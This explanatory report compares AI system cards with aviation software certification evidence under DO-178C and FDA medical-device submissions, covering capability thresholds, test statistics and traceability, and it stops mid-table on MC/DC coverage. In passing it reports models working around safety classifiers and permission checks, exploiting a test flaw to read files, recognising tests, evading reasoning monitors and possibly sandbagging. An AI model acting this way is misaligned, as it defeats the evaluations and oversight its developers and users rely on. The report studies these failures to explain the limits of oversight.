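# AI system cards compared with certification evidence in aviation and medical devices

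## What system cards and certification evidence are

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about one of its models, usually on the day of release. The developer describes what the model can do, how testers probed it for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, what they found, and which safeguards the company has added, such as refusal training, monitoring, and classifiers (automatic filters that block certain requests and answers).

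Makers of aircraft systems and medical devices also write at length about the safety of their products, but for a regulator that can reject them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new aircraft design meets the airworthiness rules before approving it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review a file on most moderate- or high-risk medical devices before the maker may sell them. An applicant's evidence package consists of the records it must create, keep and show to the regulator.

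### Where system cards came from

The system card developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed in a paper presented in 2019. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an independent comparison of eight release documents from four laboratories, describes the original idea as modest: a short document that accompanies a trained model and reports its details, intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Intended use means the stated purpose, users and conditions for which a product has been assessed, and the term is also very important in medical-device law.

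A model card describes a model by itself, but people usually use a model inside a product, with an interface, filters, connections to other software and standing instructions from the company that runs it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from engineers at the software company Red Hat, compares the model to an engine that goes nowhere without a car around it. The paper credits Meta with formalizing the system card on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet. Meta later published 22 system cards, written for ordinary users, on the systems that rank posts and videos on Facebook and Instagram.

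OpenAI used the term "system card" in a different sense for its GPT-4 model in 2023. The GPT-4 card described the dangers OpenAI had found before release and what it had done about them, and Samadi credits it with helping to establish the form that the large laboratories now use. It relied on vivid examples, and OpenAI admitted in it that its mitigations were limited and in some cases brittle. Later cards were more structured. The GPT-4o card included scorecards that rated the model by category of risk. The overall rating was medium because persuasion, the riskiest category, was rated medium. Anthropic's 124-page card for Claude 4 explained that the company released one of the models under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability in weapons-related science.

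OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents called "system cards". Google issues model cards and puts the more extensive risk analysis in a separate report, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, and Meta called its 2026 document on the Muse Spark model a "Safety & Preparedness Report". Usage varies even within one company. Anthropic noted in the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page, but its entry four days later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card". No shared standard fixes the structure or content of these documents, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues think this confuses organizations that want to compare products.

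System cards began as a voluntary practice. No law obliged OpenAI to publish one for GPT-4, and each developer chose what to include. Some laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now require parts of the content.

### What a current card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, is a good example of a long modern system card, with nine numbered sections and more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organizations.

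After an introduction on training data, the paid workers who help rate and attack the model, and outside testing, about thirty pages cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risk. These pages are mainly about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards under the policy. On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon (its CB-1 level), but could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one (CB-2). It holds the second judgment "with some uncertainty". The same section covers the model's ability to speed up AI research and an estimate of the risk that the model acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic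 harm from such actions from very low to low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity testing.

The next section, on cybersecurity, reports tests of how well the model finds and exploits software flaws and how well the safeguards hold when testers try to get around them. The section on harmlessness covers ordinary misuse, child safety, conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and political bias. A shorter section covers agents, which are models that act through software tools. Anthropic measured for it how often the model goes along with malicious tasks and how well it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read.

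The longest part, nearly fifty pages, is the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. Anthropic drew on its monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of training data, automated audits that put the model in tempting situations, and tests of the model's honesty and its ability to evade oversight. The next section spends about 27 pages on the model's own welfare, a subject with no counterpart in aviation or medicine. The last section before the appendix contains forty pages of benchmark scores in coding, mathematics, office work and the life sciences, which are as useful for sales as for safety review.

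Anthropic publishes some results that reflect poorly on its models. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. It also reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. However, Anthropic itself rated that incident as low severity, and it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Anthropic also does not claim that a system card is complete. One of its periodic risk reports describes system cards as analysis of "some dimensions of risk" and leaves broader treatment to the risk reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months.

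Other developers organize their system cards differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, is a web page that opens with a change log and a seven-point safety overview. It then covers training, the safeguards OpenAI applies when its own staff use the model, responses to harmful requests, and resistance to attack. Many of its tables compare Astra with OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI cautions that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the policies, graders and test sets keep changing. A reader comparing the safety of Astra and Mythos 5.1 has to use two documents with different tests and thresholds.

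System cards also appear in quick succession. Anthropic publishes one with every model release, and three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card it issued another *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5.5. On November 9 it announced two more models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and published a card with them. The blogger thezvi, who regularly reviews these documents, found in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the new card's summary of training did not differ meaningfully from those in earlier cards. The technology site TecAdmin's roundup, *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within a ten-day span that month.

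### What an aircraft software applicant produces

DO-178C is the industry standard for airborne software. RTCA, an American body, published the first version in 1981 and the current one in 2011, according to its *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. The European body EUROCAE publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C.

DO-178C is a standard, not a law. The FAA's advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. An applicant who uses it must follow it in all applicable respects. The standard gives objectives for each stage of the work, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that would show an applicant has met them. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which runs from A,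 where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

Section 11 of DO-178C describes 22 kinds of record, which engineers call life cycle data. They fall into a few families:

- Plans, which the applicant writes before development starts. The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification tells the authority what the software will do, what level it has and how the applicant means to comply. Four more plans cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.
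- House rules for writing requirements, designs and code.
- The software itself in its successive forms: requirements, design description, source code, the executable program that runs on the aircraft, and any separate data files that change how the program behaves.
- Verification records. These comprise the test cases and procedures, their results, and trace data that connect requirements to code and tests.
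- Records of control, such as problem reports, quality assurance records, a log of changes, and two indexes. The Software Configuration Index identifies exactly which version the applicant is putting forward, and a companion index identifies the tools and equipment that produced it.
- The Software Accomplishment Summary, which the applicant writes at the end to report what it did, where it departed from the plan and which problems remain open.

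Only three of these routinely go to the authority. Section 9.3 of the standard lists them as the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the Software Configuration Index and the Software Accomplishment Summary. The first describes what the applicant intends to do, the second identifies the product exactly, and the third reports how the plan was carried out. The FAA directs applicants to send these to the office handling the project. Everything else stays on the premises of the applicant, who should produce any of it on request, along with "any other data needed to substantiate" that the objectives have been met.

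This arrangement keeps the submitted paperwork short because the summary does not have to include the proof. An FAA engineer who doubts a line in it can ask for the test results, the test procedure and the source code. The FAA does not always use that power in full. It may decide not to take part in the liaison process for a given project, but the applicant must still create the records, and satisfies the liaison objectives by producing the required data.

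The FAA approves software only as part of an aircraft, engine or propeller design, through a type certificate, or as part of a piece of equipment, through a technical standard order authorization. Approval has to be considered again when the same program is used in a different aircraft, since the consequences of a failure may differ.

### What a device maker sends to the FDA

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines which premarket submission the maker must file. Makers of most Class I devices, such as simple bandages, file nothing before sale. There are three main routes for the rest.

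A 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is the usual route to market for Class II devices. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market, called the "predicate". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or a different technology that performs as well and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Most of the argument in a 510(k) is about similarity to the predicate, so the FDA does not judge the new device's safety from first principles.

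Makers of novel devices of low or moderate risk can file a De Novo request when no predicate exists. The maker must show that general controls, with or without special controls written for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. When the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device category, and later makers can file a 510(k) with the first device as their predicate.

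Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to Class III devices, which typically support life or pose a serious risk of injury. The maker must give the FDA valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

Whichever route applies, a device that contains software needs a software file. The FDA sets out its recommendations in *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced 2005 guidance. The maker describes the software and what it does, and supplies a risk management file that lists and rates the hazards and records the measures against each. It also supplies the software requirements, architecture diagrams, an account of how it develops and maintains the software and controls its versions, test reports, a version history, and a list of known unfixed bugs, with the reason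 each is tolerable. Where a software failure could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA expects more, including the detailed design specification and the test protocols and reports for individual software units. The submission also includes labeling, bench tests and sometimes clinical data. The maker's remaining design records stay at the company, where FDA investigators can inspect them.

The FDA clears medical devices through a 510(k), grants De Novo requests, and approves devices through premarket approval, so the common phrase "FDA certified" is wrong. These terms refer to different decisions by the agency. The maker of a cleared device has shown that it is equivalent to another device on the market, and under federal regulations, presenting that clearance as official approval is misbranding. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator issues certificates.

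### The three documents side by side

| | System card | DO-178C evidence package | FDA premarket submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The AI developer | The applicant for approval of the aircraft or equipment, with its software suppliers | The device maker |
| Main reader | The public, customers, researchers and the press | The FAA or another aviation authority | FDA reviewers |
| Timing | At release, with later edits | From before development until approval, with updates for later changes | Before sale, with new filings for significant changes |
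| Who may refuse | In the United States, no regulator; the developer decides whether to release | The aviation authority | The FDA |
| What happens on refusal | No formal refusal exists; a customer can decline to buy | The design or equipment gets no approval until the applicant corrects the shortfall | The maker may not lawfully sell the device; it can add data, file again or try another route |

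AI developers also have their own checks. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, and it paused work that did not comply with the new safeguards until it did. Such a check can stop a release, but the company that wants the release also writes the test, interprets the result and decides whether to proceed. If it judged wrongly, it would still publish the system card. Samadi observes that developers often keep the evidence most important to the decision internal, even as the public document grows longer.

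An applicant seeking approval for aircraft software states in advance what it will prove and how, so a reviewer can compare the final summary with the plan. Outside readers get a system card after testing is over, and they see the evaluations the developer chose to report. Unless the developer's published framework committed it to a particular test, they have no earlier document that would let them notice the test is missing.

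### Why a defense buyer might use a system card

When a defense ministry wants to use a general-purpose model, the developer has already trained it for the commercial market, without military requirements and with no reason to keep records for a military reviewer. The system card, however, already exists and is free. Much of it bears on military use, including whether planted instructions can hijack the model, whether it stays within its permissions, whether it invents facts, and whether monitoring would catch it misbehaving. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An official planning to connect the model to a logistics network would want to know that and could hardly have measured it alone. Some of the tests also require versions of the model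 with the safeguards removed, which developers do not ordinarily give to customers.

A developer chooses which uses to assess its model for. OpenAI ran many of the Astra safety tests without the production safeguards, to see how the model itself behaves, but a ministry might run Astra behind OpenAI's filters, the ministry's own, or a special set agreed by contract. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but respond differently to a user who asks for help with an exploit. An official who reads a reassuring figure in the card therefore has to find out which configuration Anthropic tested and which one the ministry would receive.

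## The safety standard each document must meet

Aviation authorities grade software by the consequences of its failure, and the FDA grades a device by the risk it poses to people under its intended use. In both fields, applicants must provide more evidence as the danger rises, and officials can reject an applicant's grading. AI developers grade a model by its capabilities, using scales they wrote themselves.

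### From failure condition to software level

Before anyone writes software for an aircraft, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or gave wrong results. They call each such event a failure condition and assign it to one of five severity classes. If both pilots' displays showed the wrong pitch and bank in cloud, the crew could fly into the ground without knowing it, so that condition is catastrophic. A fault in the seat-back films is in the lowest class because it has no effect on safety.

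The level assigned to aircraft software normally depends on the worst failure condition the software could cause. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes certifying AI by statistical tests, traces the levels to ARP 4754, the industry guideline for developing whole aircraft systems. The level determines how many DO-178C objectives apply, and the FAA expects the applicant to satisfy every objective that applies.

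| Software level | Worst failure condition | Limit on that condition, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths of most or all on board, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew close to losing control | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
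| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B. The applicant must show by test that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, and must check any machine code that it cannot trace back to the source code. Level A also requires someone other than the author to do the checking for 30 objectives, compared with 18 at level B. Requirements drop the most at level D, where the applicant tests the program against its high-level requirements but need not verify the detailed design or the code. The FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design at level D.

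### Why the one-in-a-billion figure does not apply to software

The limits in the third column apply to the aircraft's systems as a whole, including hardware, sensors and backups. Regulators derived the strictest limit from accident records. Airliners of an earlier generation had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gave a target of one accident per ten million flight hours for all systems combined. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which leaves one per billion flight hours for each. They also required that no single failure, however unlikely, be able to cause a catastrophe.

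Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware because parts fail at rates they can measure. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails equally often, multiplying the two rates gives a one in ten billion chance of losing both in the same hour. This calculation does not work for two computers that run the same program, because they contain the same bugs and an input that makes one fail makes the other fail at the same moment. DO-178C therefore states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use the level as they use the failure rate of a part.

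Levy and Perl correctly describe one in a billion as a requirement on a critical function such as flight control. They also take it as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems, but applicants calculate failure rates only for the hardware. For the software, they show that they met the required objectives, and nobody has measured whether the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

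### Equivalent devices and safe devices

Congress defined the three device classes by how much control a device needs. General controls, such as labeling rules and the duty to report injuries, are enough for Class I. Class II devices also need special controls, such as particular performance tests. Class III is for riskier devices, for which those controls would not give enough assurance.

For Class III devices, the FDA asks whether there is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under its regulations, a device counts as safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended and with proper directions. To count as effective, it must give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. Neither definition specifies a failure rate, so an artificial heart valve that will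 kill some patients can still meet the standard if more would die without it.

A 510(k) must show that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate, which is weak evidence if the predicate itself was never shown to be safe and effective. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, studied the process in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it. The institute's committee reasoned that many devices were cleared through a chain of predicates going back to products already on sale when the law took effect in 1976, and that no one had systematically assessed those products.

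The FDA also sets two levels of documentation for device software, which its staff explained in the webinar slides for *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance* (2023). The FDA expects Enhanced documentation for software that could kill or seriously injure someone, and a less detailed file, called Basic documentation, for other software. A forehead thermometer needs only Basic documentation, while a hospital ventilator needs Enhanced because badly timed breaths could kill a patient. Class III devices generally need Enhanced documentation too, unless the maker explains why Basic is enough.

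The maker must judge the risk, including the risk from foreseeable misuse and weak cybersecurity, before it takes any protective measures into account. Otherwise a ventilator maker could cite the alarm as a reason to send less evidence about the software that runs it. Enhanced documentation gives the FDA the full plan for managing versions and maintenance instead of the summary in a Basic file.

The documentation level affects only what the device maker submits to the FDA. In the transcript of the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2023), staff stressed that the agency does not recommend any particular way of developing or testing device software. An aircraft supplier moving from level C to level A has to do more engineering work, while a device maker moving from Basic to Enhanced documentation mostly has to show more of the work it has done.

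### Capability thresholds

Developers of general-purpose models ask whether a model could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one, and they set capability thresholds at the levels of ability that would make this plausible.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model rated Critical could open new ones. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

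GPT-5.6 Sol, released before Astra, stayed at High. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and in September it rated the model Critical and released it with stronger protections against misuse and misbehavior. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a hacking model released to a small group of vetted customers in November. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, according to passages of its system card that thezvi quotes. These ratings change the conditions of release, and OpenAI decides which conditions are enough.

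The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons work in much the same way. Anthropic judged that both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The Mythos 5.1 card shows how much depends on the developer's interpretation of a score. Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without refusal training could run influence campaigns, and the score fell inside the range it associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and because the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic chose the range, ran the test and also decided that the score did not count.

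Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly numerical, and it has proved harder to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

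To apply the second test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI. According to an unofficial summary of its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, Anthropic saw faster gains than the earlier trend but attributed them to human research. In August it put the speed-up at less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked that claim with access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, and that most researchers involved on both sides still leaned toward "not crossed".

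Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR estimated about a twofold speedup for October, with a range from 1.3 to 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, responded that AI is speeding up the research but that it is hard to tell exactly how much. Because the range is so wide, the measurements alone cannot establish whether the company is above or below two.

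In the card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's pace. Still, a customer who read only the system card would not have learned that Anthropic had reached its own threshold.

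### Who can change the thresholds

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures did not keep up with its models. In version 3, from February 2026, it separated its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

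One of the complaints against Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is that the company gave up its commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be right, but a buyer who had relied on the old commitment had no say in its removal.

The new policy relies more on publication. Besides its risk reports, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and archives those it has completed or substantially changed. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as all its outside bounty hunters combined. Anthropic declared the goal met on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing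 its automated system with bounty programs run between April and September. Outsiders can follow what changed and when, but Anthropic itself judged that the goal had been met.

More revisions are likely. Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 after Astra approached the Critical level, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In 2025, it had already dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, which had decided GPT-4o's overall rating a year earlier. These changes may tighten a framework as easily as loosen it, and developers learn things about their models that justify revision. But a developer can change its standard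 while one of its models is close to the limit.

Aviation standards change too, but an applicant cannot change them for its own project. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee, with members from industry and government, spent about six years on DO-178C. The FAA still lets applicants with established processes under the previous version, DO-178B, use them for new software, subject to six conditions, including that the applicant not claim to have satisfied DO-178C.

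### A fixed use and a general-purpose model

A device's intended use limits the questions a reviewer has to ask. A forehead thermometer, for example, is meant for occasional body temperature readings at home or in a clinic, so a reviewer can work out what a wrong reading would lead to and decide how much accuracy is enough. FDA staff count each distinct purpose of a product as a separate function, so software that stores, transfers and analyzes data has three functions.

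Nobody can draw up such a list of failure conditions for a general-purpose model, because the same model may summarize a contract or help plan fuel deliveries, and a wrong answer matters far more in one case than in the other. Developers instead grade the worst things a person could do with the model, or the worst things the model could do by itself, because those dangers exist in almost any setting.

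The thresholds therefore do not cover ordinary errors. A model that invents a bridge's weight limit has not crossed CB-1 or reached High, though the mistake could kill a vehicle crew. System cards report scores for factual accuracy, but the developers set no pass mark for a particular job. A ministry has to name the function, imagine it failing, and decide how bad that would be, as aircraft engineers do at the start of a project.

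### What a clean test result proves

Suppose that testers give a model n prompts and it never fails. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero, and simple arithmetic gives an upper limit. If each trial is independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718. Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ 2.996, so p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

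After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If people used the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. One failure among the 1,000 prompts would raise the upper bound to about 0.47%. To support a rate below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

The same rule explains why nobody tests aircraft software long enough to show that it fails at most once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and even if a program ran that long without failing, the upper bound on its failure rate would be three in a billion hours, three times the limit. Reaching the limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand test rigs working day and night. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based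 Systems* (1993) that if testers know only that a program has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Levy and Perl propose a way around the limit. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Engineers would then vary an input at random many times and record how confident the model is in its highest-scoring wrong answer each time. If those confidence scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the engineers can estimate the chance of a failure too rare to appear in the sample. Levy and Perl report that the method came within 1% of exact calculations for aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons.

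The extra precision comes from assuming a shape for the curve, and Levy and Perl concede that the scores do not always have that shape. They also leave deliberate attacks out of the calculation, so their certificate is a poor fit for a chatbot that strangers will try to trick or a military system that faces an enemy.

### When a model recognizes the test

The rule of three depends on several assumptions. The trials must be independent, but a thousand prompts written from ten templates may behave more like ten trials. The tested system must be the one in use, with the same safeguards. The grader must notice every failure. The test prompts must also resemble real use, which is difficult because small changes in wording can affect the results. Levy and Perl cite research in which large language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor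 changes in form.

The last assumption fails if the model can recognize a test, and adding more prompts does not fix this. Suppose the model always behaves well on prompts it recognizes as tests, and that it recognizes a share r of the n prompts. Only the other n(1 − r) prompts provide evidence about its behavior in real use, so the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − r)). If the model recognizes 900 of 1,000 prompts, a perfect score bounds the failure rate at 3%, ten times the apparent 0.3%. If it recognizes all of them, the score provides no evidence about real use.

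Even the corrected figure is generous, because the prompts that fool the model may be the easy or unusual ones. Testers also cannot observe r directly. They can look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without writing that down. According to passages of the card quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

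The same problem affects capability thresholds, because a model could do badly on purpose to appear less dangerous than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on one set of OpenAI's biology tests, yet the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Thezvi suspects sandbagging, but OpenAI and Sequitur used different tests, and two experts who examined the model independently also found it weak at thinking up threats.

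Conventional software can recognize a test only if someone programs it to. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly during them, and they polluted far more on the road. An inspector with the source code could have found those instructions. A language model can learn the signs of a test from its training data without anyone programming it to, and an inspector cannot read its weights as a list of rules.

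Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations and by monitoring the model after release. A popular model may handle millions of conversations in a day, whereas an aircraft maker cannot collect a billion hours of evidence before an aircraft enters service. However, monitoring can miss failures, and it finds the others only after they have happened.

### Why process standards seem to work

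If testing cannot establish that aircraft software is safe enough, it is not obvious why meeting 71 objectives should. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, raised this question in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011). He argued that the approach appears to work, but nobody can say exactly why. DO-178C is mostly about whether a program correctly implements its requirements. It does not connect the two additional objectives at level A with a limit a hundred times stricter than the one at level B.

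The standard has a good safety record. Levy and Perl state that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under it. That claim depends heavily on what counts as a software failure. In the two 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software followed its specification, but the specification was dangerous. Rushby also traced serious incidents to flawed requirements that programmers had implemented correctly.

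One explanation, which Rushby favors, is that careful development gives confidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked through the mathematics in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). If f is the probability that the program is free of such faults, then:

P(no failure in n hours) = f + (1 − f) × P(a faulty program survives n hours)

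The first term does not shrink as n grows. If engineers are justified in being 99% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, it has at least a 99% chance of getting through the fleet's whole working life without a dangerous failure. With testing alone, a million clean hours would still allow 300 failures over the next hundred million. On this account, the objectives raise f, and the early months of service help expose the programs that do have dangerous faults.

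The 99% figure is the weak point. No one can calculate it from the fact that an applicant met the objectives, so it remains an expert's judgment. It also covers only faults in the program, while the known accidents and incidents appear to come from mistakes in the requirements.

Others credit experienced engineers, backup systems, slow and cautious changes to proven designs, and thorough accident investigations, rather than the standard itself, for the safety of aircraft software. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council report, found little hard evidence that following a prescribed process makes software dependable. If these other factors matter most, a newcomer could meet every objective in the standard and still produce worse software. Rushby concluded that because nobody knows which parts of the system keep aircraft safe, changing any of them is risky.

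AI developers cannot rely on either explanation yet. The mathematics of a possibly faultless program needs a specification that defines a fault, and a general-purpose model has none. Testers also keep finding jailbreaks in current models and reporting them in system cards, so f is effectively zero and only the second term remains. As for the surroundings, aviation built up its habits over decades, with designs that stay in service for years, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks.

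## Traceability from requirement to test result

An applicant for aircraft certification has to show which code implements each software requirement and which test checks it. Engineers call these links traceability, and a reviewer can follow them in either direction.

### The chain in aircraft software

DO-178C applicants link six kinds of record:

1. System requirements, in which engineers set out what the aircraft or one of its systems must do.
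2. High-level requirements, in which the software team sets out what the program must do to meet them.
3. Low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.
4. Source code.
5. Test cases, with inputs, expected results and procedures for running them.
6. Test results.

The software team also adds requirements that do not come from any system requirement, such as how often the program reads a sensor. It must pass these "derived requirements" to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system, because the requirements may have effects the software team cannot see. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists traceability and the handling of derived requirements among the topics that changed between DO-178B and DO-178C.

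Consider a supplier writing the software that warns pilots when the autopilot disconnects. If the crew misses the disconnection, nobody may be flying the aircraft. An invented and much shortened set of records could look like this:

| Record | Content | Traces up to |
|---|---|---|
| SYS-12 | The system shall warn both pilots with a distinctive horn whenever the autopilot disengages | The aircraft's safety assessment |
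| HLR-31 | The software shall start the horn within 200 milliseconds of the autopilot disengaging | SYS-12 |
| HLR-32 | The software shall keep the horn on until a pilot presses the silence button | SYS-12 |
| LLR-87 | Every 50 milliseconds, the software shall set the horn to on if the autopilot has just disengaged, or if the horn is already sounding and no pilot has silenced it, and otherwise to off | HLR-31, HLR-32 |
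| Code | `horn = just_off or (sounding and not silenced)` | LLR-87 |
| TC-140 | Disengage the autopilot; expect the horn within 200 milliseconds | HLR-31 |
| TC-141 | Let the horn sound for ten seconds, then press the silence button; expect the horn to stop then and not before | HLR-32 |
| Results | TC-140: horn after 62 milliseconds, pass. TC-141: pass. Both on software version 4.2 | TC-140, TC-141 |

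An FAA engineer can start at SYS-12 and read down to the results. If HLR-32 had no test, the engineer would see that nobody had checked whether the horn keeps sounding. If the program also contained a line that lowered the horn's volume at night, an engineer reading up from that line would find no requirement for it. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that such code is a certification finding even when it works correctly.

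### What structural coverage finds

People enter trace links and can make mistakes. As a separate check, engineers measure structural coverage by running the tests they wrote from the requirements and recording which parts of the program those tests exercised.

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Engineers call level A's condition-by-condition requirement modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The horn's line of code is a decision with three conditions:

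| Test | Autopilot just disengaged | Horn already sounding | Pilot has silenced it | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | On |
| 2 | No | No | No | Off |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | On |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Off |

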